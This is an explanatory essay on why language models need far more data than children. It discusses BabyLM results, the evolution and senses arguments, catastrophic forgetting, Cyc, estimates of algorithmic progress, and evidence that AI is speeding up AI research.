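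The organisers decided that training on the same text hundreds of times was unlike how children learn, so from 2025 they limited models to about ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Strict winner on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. It averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of the previous year's GPT-BERT, which was retrained under the new limit as a baseline. The Strict-Small winner, whose training concentrated on the words it predicted least well, scored 58.3 and beat its baselines by one point. Many contestants tried giving models simple sentences first, as parents might, but this rarely helped much.

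The limit also applied to the 2026 entries in the table, which partly explains their lower scores. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) still listed GPT-BERT's 81% and 86% as the best BLiMP results among the models it reviewed.

These models do best on grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the top Strict score so far on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, is 59.5%, where guessing gets 50%. Another test describes objects going into and out of boxes and asks which of five answers gives a box's current contents. The four Strict models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) scored between 16% and 22%, about what guessing would get. Models that can't keep track of what is in a box are unlikely to follow a story about a marble or a flower.

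Wilcox and colleagues found that BabyLM models often repeat themselves or write nonsense, and are poor at learning from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that they learn poorly from examples because they lack induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In other research, induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 16 to 31 times as many words as a ten-year-old from a talkative home has heard. Frank points out that even a child from a quiet home can learn a new board game at school.

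Llama 2 trained on about two trillion tokens and scored 84% on BLiMP, a test of grammar. That was slightly less than ELC-BERT scored after training on 100 million words. Llama 2 was far better at writing and following instructions, though, so most of the extra text seems to improve something other than grammar.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, restricted the content of the training text instead of the amount. They filtered web text to keep what American children learn up to fifth grade (about age 11), then used it to train models of up to five billion parameters. The models can chat, but their training text ran to 88 billion tokens, about 550 times the number of words a child in a talkative home hears by age ten. Making the models bigger, training them further or putting examples in the prompt improved their performance on material the curriculum covered, but did little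 for harder material. Children who finish fifth grade go on to learn algebra, though they get new lessons to help them.

### Why bigger is not always better

Wilcox and colleagues argue that researchers who study how people learn and process language need models trained on about as many words as a person encounters. They do not claim that small models are better at language in general.

Their first reason concerns an old dispute in linguistics. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can", the main clause's helping verb, to the front. Moving the first helping verb in the sentence gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Most sentences children hear fit both rules, yet children reliably learn the right one. Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints on the grammars they consider. A network without such constraints could show that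 they are unnecessary, but only if it learned from the sort of evidence a child gets. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen thousands of the rare sentences that fit only the right rule, and even linguistics textbooks that explain it.

People read predictable words faster, so a language model's word probabilities can be used to forecast how long people will spend on each word. These forecasts at first got better as models improved, but with the largest recent models they have got worse, possibly because those models predict rare words too well. This is decent evidence that bigger models process text less like people do, even as they get better at using it.

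Wilcox and colleagues think BabyLM counts against Chomsky's argument, because the models did about as well on the disputed kinds of sentence in BLiMP as on the rest. Bazin and colleagues disagree. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words did much worse on tests aimed at the rarer constructions in the dispute, and barely beat guessing on questions like the one about the dog. The targeted tests seem the better evidence, though they mostly used plainer models than the contest winners. Bazin and colleagues add that failure doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a different kind of network might succeed.

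### What evolution supplies

Frank lists several possible reasons why children need so little data. The first is that evolution prepared them. Some psychologists think infants start with "core knowledge" of objects, people and events, and others think the structure of the brain lets them acquire it very quickly.

A common objection to comparing word counts is that it ignores evolution. A new network starts with random parameters, while a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. If evolution counts as training, comparing words alone is unfair because it leaves out an enormous amount of the child's training.

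The reply is right that children don't start from nothing, but they can inherit only so much. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained language model. It does have room for some starting assumptions and a good way of learning, and the latter may be just what AI lacks. Humans also haven't had time to evolve an ability specifically for reading, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. (Sutskever makes a similar argument about mathematics and programming.) A child who learns to read must be relying on older abilities, such as speech and vision, or on a general talent for learning.

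### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things people talk about. LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and so receives about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, more than all the text used to train Llama 3. But most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment before, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

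In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a machine could learn from one child's experience. A boy called Sam had worn a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of six and 25 months. They used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of his waking life, and trained a network like this:

1. One part turned a video frame into a list of numbers.
2. Another part did the same for the words someone was saying at the time.
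3. Training made the two lists more alike when frame and words belonged together, and less alike when they didn't.

They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from Sam's video. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, got 67%. So a general learning method can attach some words to objects without any built-in knowledge of language. However, the test covered only 22 concepts, and the network scored 35% on pictures that didn't come from the video. It also received the speech as written words, while Sam had to pick words out of a stream of sound.

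More recently, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of a network trained on a thousand days of audio recordings from infants' surroundings grew at a pace that matched real children's.

Adding pictures has been disappointing in BabyLM. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the track for text and images ever beat the organisers' baselines, and that the track has now been merged into the others. This may reflect current ways of combining words and pictures more than how children learn. Still, children born blind learn to speak fluently, with modest delays at most, so sight can't be the main explanation for the gap.

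### Whether conversation helps

Frank's next explanation is that children learn through conversation. Adults simplify what they say, respond to mistakes and talk about what a child is looking at. As support, Frank notes that training chatbots on human feedback made them much better at replying sensibly. But developers give that feedback to models already trained on trillions of words, so the improvement doesn't show that feedback reduces the amount of text a model needs.

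The 2025 BabyLM competition tested this more directly. In the best interactive entry, a small model continued a story and a larger one graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on language tasks, against 54.1 for the interactive baseline, and no interactive entry beat the best models in the Strict track. Simplified speech has also had mixed effects. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Tsimane children in Bolivia learn their language despite hearing very little speech directed at them.

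The experiments don't show whether simplified speech matters less than many psychologists thought, or whether children get something from it that these networks can't, such as knowing that the speaker is their mother.

### Whether the tests are fair

Part of the difference might come from testing. Psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of help, while researchers ask models to reason about anything on the internet. Frank recommends giving both the same tests.

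Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave children and AI models puzzles such as "If *a b* becomes *a c*, what does *j k* become?", using the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) reports that children aged seven to nine easily beat four leading models. Unlike the children, the models did not cope with the unfamiliar alphabets. Models have since learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so the same test might well go differently now.

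Differences in testing can't explain the whole gap. Frank notes that adults pass most of the tests researchers give to language models, and that even a very well-read adult has encountered less than a thousandth as many words as the models.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

People learn throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. One reason is that training a model on new material tends to damage its old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

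A network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can show how learning a new task can undo an old one. The old task is to give *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 works. The new task is to give *a* alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, so the answer to the old task becomes 4. The values *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would get both right. Training on a mixture of both tasks would reach them, but training on the new task alone doesn't change *b*, because the penalty doesn't include errors on the old task.

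Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, measured this with school material for children up to about ten. They had a language model write 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and instructions in five stages, then trained a small model of 135 million parameters on them in different ways. The scores add up marks on three kinds of question:

| Training | First-stage skills | Last-stage skills |
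|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 12.62 | 6.73 |
| All five stages, in order | 11.56 | 10.44 |
| All five stages, mixed together | 12.73 | 9.79 |

Learning the stages in order, as a pupil does, made the model best at the newest material but lowered its score on the oldest by about a point. The forgetting was mild, probably because later lessons still used many of the earlier skills. Fine-tuning a model on something unrelated can cause much more forgetting.

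The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples in with the new. Brains seem to do something similar, since they replay some past experience, including during sleep. *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) describes a network that learned no words from two years of child-like experience until it could revisit that experience. Replay takes a lot of computation for a large model, though. Repeating even 1% of Llama 3's training text means processing 150 billion tokens, too much to do every time a user corrects a mistake.

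### What notes can replace

Developers mostly get around the problem by giving the model text to read instead of changing its parameters. The model can keep a long conversation in its context, the text it is currently processing, or save notes in files and look them up later. This is enough for a shopping list or a user's preferences. If everyone's assistants shared their notes, an assistant could even warn the next person about Sutton's flooded kitchen.

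One limit is how much text a model can take in at once. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, roughly what a child in a talkative home hears in three weeks. Files can hold far more, but the model then has to find the right passage, which is often the hard part with a long novel.

It is less clear how far notes can replace practice. A person who reads a good book about chess still has to play many games before following its advice becomes automatic, and a model that consults notes has to work through them again each time. In Li and colleagues' experiments, examples in the prompt helped models use what they had learned in training but hardly took them beyond it. Those models were small, and GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that strong models can learn quite a lot this way. But nobody has shown that notes can replace months of experience in a job.

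### Whether a costly learner can arrive

We can conclude that a machine which learns so differently from a child can't reach the same level only if we also assume that it will run out of data, money or time first.

Needing far more practice than a person doesn't always stop a machine from performing well. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, perhaps a thousand times as many as a grandmaster plays in a lifetime, and became far stronger than any grandmaster. Its inefficiency didn't matter because practice games were easy to generate. Language models reached high scores on reading tests in a similar way, since people had already written trillions of words for them to learn from.

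Every child has to learn from the beginning, but a machine also has to learn only once because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. If 100 million people use a model that was trained on 11 trillion words, that is about 110,000 words per person, which a child in a talkative home hears in less than four days.

The premise is much more plausible where practice is scarce. A new employee can learn a small firm's habits from a few weeks of mistakes, but no developer can repeat those weeks 90,000 times. Robots have a similar problem because they can't practise in the real world at the speed of a chess program, though simulations may help. Good public text is also expected to run short, so models can't keep improving just by training on more of it. For tasks like these, learning efficiently could be the only practical way to reach human level.

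Whether the gap is one of kind therefore depends on the goal. Inefficient methods have mostly been enough for a machine to read a story as well as a ten-year-old, but they are far from teaching it to do so from only as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. The best BabyLM grammar score has risen by about one point since 2023, and the models still can't hold a sensible conversation. This suggests that learning as efficiently as a child will take a new method, but most BabyLM teams are small academic groups, and the large companies have had little reason to try while more text was available.

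## Whether progress has come from more effort on known methods or from new ideas

Nobody yet knows whether machines will need a new method to learn as efficiently as a child, but we can look at how they got the abilities they already have. If those came mostly from more effort on known methods, it is reasonable to expect more of the same to work. We start with Cyc, whose developers worked on a single method for nearly forty years.

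### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in Austin, Texas, in 1984. He wanted a computer to have common sense, for example to know that you have to carry a glass of milk upright and that dead people don't buy things. His staff wrote each fact in a logical language so a program could combine facts and draw conclusions. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He also expected Cyc to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn most of the rest by reading.

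By the time Lenat died in 2023, the project had used about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and Cyc contained about 30 million assertions. The labour was nearly six times what he had estimated. The number of assertions was 120 times his estimate, though his estimate was for rules and many of the assertions were simple facts.

Cyc could do some things that were remarkable for the 1990s. Asked for a picture of a happy person, it found one captioned "A man watching his daughter take her first step". The caption doesn't mention happiness, so Cyc had to work out that parents love their children and are glad when their children achieve something. Later, the Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers find groups of patients who met complicated conditions. But Cyc never learned enough by reading to replace the people writing its facts. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015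 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do.

Even Cyc needed new ideas. "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" contradict each other, so Lenat's team divided the facts into thousands of contexts, such as the real world and the novel *Dracula*. General-purpose logical reasoning was too slow for so many facts, so they added more than 1,000 special-purpose reasoning programs.

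Money doesn't explain why language models overtook Cyc. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is the same order of magnitude as Cyc's whole budget, and GPT-4 had far more usable common sense. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson. But no amount of money could have bought GPT-4's compute in 1984, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better method and how much from better computers.

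### Telling ideas from resources

We can separate the effects of effort and new ideas by estimating how well the older method would have done with the newer resources. If it would have done about as well, the progress came from the resources, but if it would still have fallen far short, the new idea was necessary. Publication dates also help. When an idea was in print for years before it made much difference, a lack of compute, data or good enough models was probably holding it back.

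Five steps lead from the reading systems of 2015 to the models of 2026:

| Step | Early version | When it changed the leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014, for translation | 2017, with the transformer |
| Pretraining on raw text | 2015 | 2018 |
| Training on people's preferences | 2017, for games and simulated robots | 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | 2022 | 2024 |
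| Agents that use tools | 2021–22 | 2025 |

In 2015, Hermann's team built a network to answer questions about news articles. It used an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, and attention, which gives the most weight to the relevant words in the text. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading. It could process all the words of a training passage at once, which suited chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as both get more compute. So although the transformer was a new idea, it was valuable largely because it made good use of more resources.

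Pretraining is the best evidence that progress came from putting more resources into known methods. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le trained an LSTM on raw text before teaching it to classify film reviews, which improved its results. GPT and BERT used a similar method in 2018 with transformers and more text, and GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2. Still, the original idea was necessary. Researchers training a bigger network only on reading questions would soon have run out of questions, whereas pretraining let them use almost any text.

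Instruction training depended least on added resources. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human examples and preferences to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the full-size version this way took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But people were judging how useful the answers were, and much of the improvement may have come from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

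Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is harder to classify. The basic formula for rewarding successful attempts dates from 1992, and in 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning whenever it reached the right answer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that the method became widespread only later because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in a million will almost certainly never succeed, while one that solves it one time in ten has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

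OpenAI came close to running the necessary comparison in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model without this kind of reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a competition mathematics exam, up from 9% for GPT-4o. The smaller o3-mini, which had the training, scored 87%. More pretraining helped a lot, but much less than reasoning training did. Reasoning models were therefore a new method compared with those in use in 2022, even though their components had already been published.

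Agents have improved more because of better models than because of a new idea. In an agent, the model writes a command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Auto-GPT, a popular program from March 2023, ran this kind of loop with GPT-4 and usually got stuck. Similar loops work far better with the models of 2026, which developers have also trained to use tools.

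In all five cases, the idea took two to five years to change the leading systems. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases by a factor of 16 to about 1,000 in that time. A missing idea might therefore already be published but need larger computers to work. LeCun's JEPA, from 2022, could be one. But the table includes only ideas that worked, and many others from the same years never did, so it can't be used to predict which idea will work next.

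### Measuring the shares

Researchers have tried to put numbers on this using "effective compute". Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 400 units, and a better recipe that needs only a third as much compute to get the same result. Its effective compute is now

400 × 3 = 1,200

because it would need 1,200 units to do as well with the old recipe. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, of which the recipe supplied a factor of three and the hardware a factor of four. Since the factors multiply, researchers often divide the credit using logarithms. The recipe gets log 3 / log 12, or 44%, and the compute gets 56%.

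Genewein and colleagues use similar figures for AI as a whole. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth a year.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each word of text contributes more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over nine years, that range runs from a 190-fold improvement to one of about 17 million-fold.

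Ho and colleagues combined ten versions of their formula and estimated that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, which accounts for 58% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They also calculated how much each factor reduced the models' prediction errors, and found that better algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of that between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. This is good evidence that most of the improvement in the years just before GPT-3 came from scaling, at least for predicting text.

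### One idea that keeps paying out

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without each improvement and measured how much compute it saved. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, the total was under 100-fold.

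Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They estimate it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. Balancing model size and training text as Hoffmann's team recommended contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplying the 352 by these two factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

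This also means that algorithms can seem to improve when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as compute grows, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so it shows no progress against that baseline.

If they are right, the result partly supports both sides. One new idea produced most of the measured gain, which supports people who expect that further breakthroughs will be needed. But most of the idea's value appeared only as companies spent more on compute, which supports those who emphasize effort on known methods. The result fits less well with Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements, or with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency gains come largely from small changes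 adding up. The experiments test this more directly than historical data can, but their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The figures also end before reasoning models appeared.

Better data also blurs the line between effort and new ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Some of the gain from newer text came from larger collections and some from better filtering, such as training a program to predict which pages will improve a model. Collecting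 more pages is clearly effort, but inventing a better filter is at least a small idea. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better recipes probably mattered mainly because they made it possible to train large models at all.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can move them by nearly a factor of ten. The way researchers measure efficiency is also biased against new ideas. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. They pointed out that this figure leaves out the progress that made such a classifier possible. Similarly, no amount of compute would have let the word-counting program of 1999 summarize a novel, so there is no ratio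 to calculate. Efficiency estimates therefore miss the cases in which a new idea closed a gap of kind.

### When AI does the research

The distinction between effort and new ideas matters less if AI can come up with the ideas. A company could then use its compute to run AI systems that do research, and they might find whatever new method was missing. The gap would still be one of kind, but more compute would help to close it.

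Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of this ability, choosing experiments. Each of their eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training text or making a model resist misuse. The test works like this:

1. A researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment.
2. A separate AI model, the same one for everybody, writes the code and runs it.
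3. The researcher reads the results and decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one processor.

If an expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task, from a group of 24 experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

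The quality of the models' final results, however, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. Some only adjusted a standard recipe, others combined published techniques, and a few changed a technique's structure. None contained a component new to the literature.

None of the human experts' solutions contained a new component either, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that AI supplies effort and not ideas. Of the experts' solutions, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, 72% combined published techniques and 8% changed a published technique. Inventing something may be a poor strategy when the goal is to improve a score with 40 hours of processor time. The test also gives researchers their problem in advance, so it doesn't measure whether they can find a good one. When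 the organisers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

### Evidence from inside a company

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so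 outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling the speed of research. The laboratory's effective compute grew twelvefold in a year, with hardware growing fourfold and its recipe improving threefold. Progress at twice that speed would mean 144-fold growth (12 × 12) in a year. If hardware still grew only fourfold, the recipe would have to improve 36-fold, which is more than three years of improvement at the earlier rate.

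Using more detailed assumptions, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. She concludes that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold speed-up its staff informally reported. The calculation depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate, and a speed-up of 1.4 would imply a much smaller effect.

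The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now all expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human ones. METR's report was their biggest reason, so their forecast is not independent evidence that METR is right.

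Better ideas might also need more hardware before they help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000, capability is still 25 until somebody builds more computers. The transformer was somewhat like this, since much of its advantage appeared only at large scale. But people may have found ideas that depend on scale because they were scaling up, and AI researchers who were short of compute could look for ideas that need less of it.

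### Whether the world sets the pace

Another objection is that some things can't be learned in a laboratory, however good the researchers are. Cotra and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), before most of the recent evidence existed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. That takes time, and people are reluctant to be experimented on. Mistakes are also harder to put right in some jobs than in others, since an error in a report is easier to correct than a wedding booked for the wrong day.

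Driverless cars are the best example. Second Thoughts pointed out that their developers could meet some problems only after solving earlier ones. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter blowing rubbish, and one that can't cope with rubbish won't meet many fire crews. Nobody had expected people to disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or a car to drive into wet concrete. Those incidents happened in 2023, and the cars have improved a great deal since. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week and 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Yet driverless cars still have trouble with roadworks, nineteen years after they first did well in a mock city. That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction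 closure.

Cotra replied that skills learned where practice is easy to get might carry over to other tasks. For example, ten million rounds of video games might reduce the number of real cases an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. She also thought that unreliability might come from a few missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes, and disappear once AI had them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion in AI progress but not stop it.

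Narayanan said he would change his mind if a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights arrived by 2026, or if AI learned a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory. He said it would also be very strong evidence if an inside look at AI companies showed that they were giving AI broad responsibilities, such as leading teams and making purchases.

METR's study offers part of that inside view, and it supports Cotra more than Narayanan. So does the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, since nobody recorded millions of examples of each of its freelance jobs. But AI research is among the fields where Narayanan's speed limit should matter least. A failed experiment usually uses up only computing time, and the result often comes back within hours. An AI system learning to run a hospital ward would have to wait weeks to see whether patients recovered, and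 it couldn't keep testing a bad idea on them to find out why it failed.
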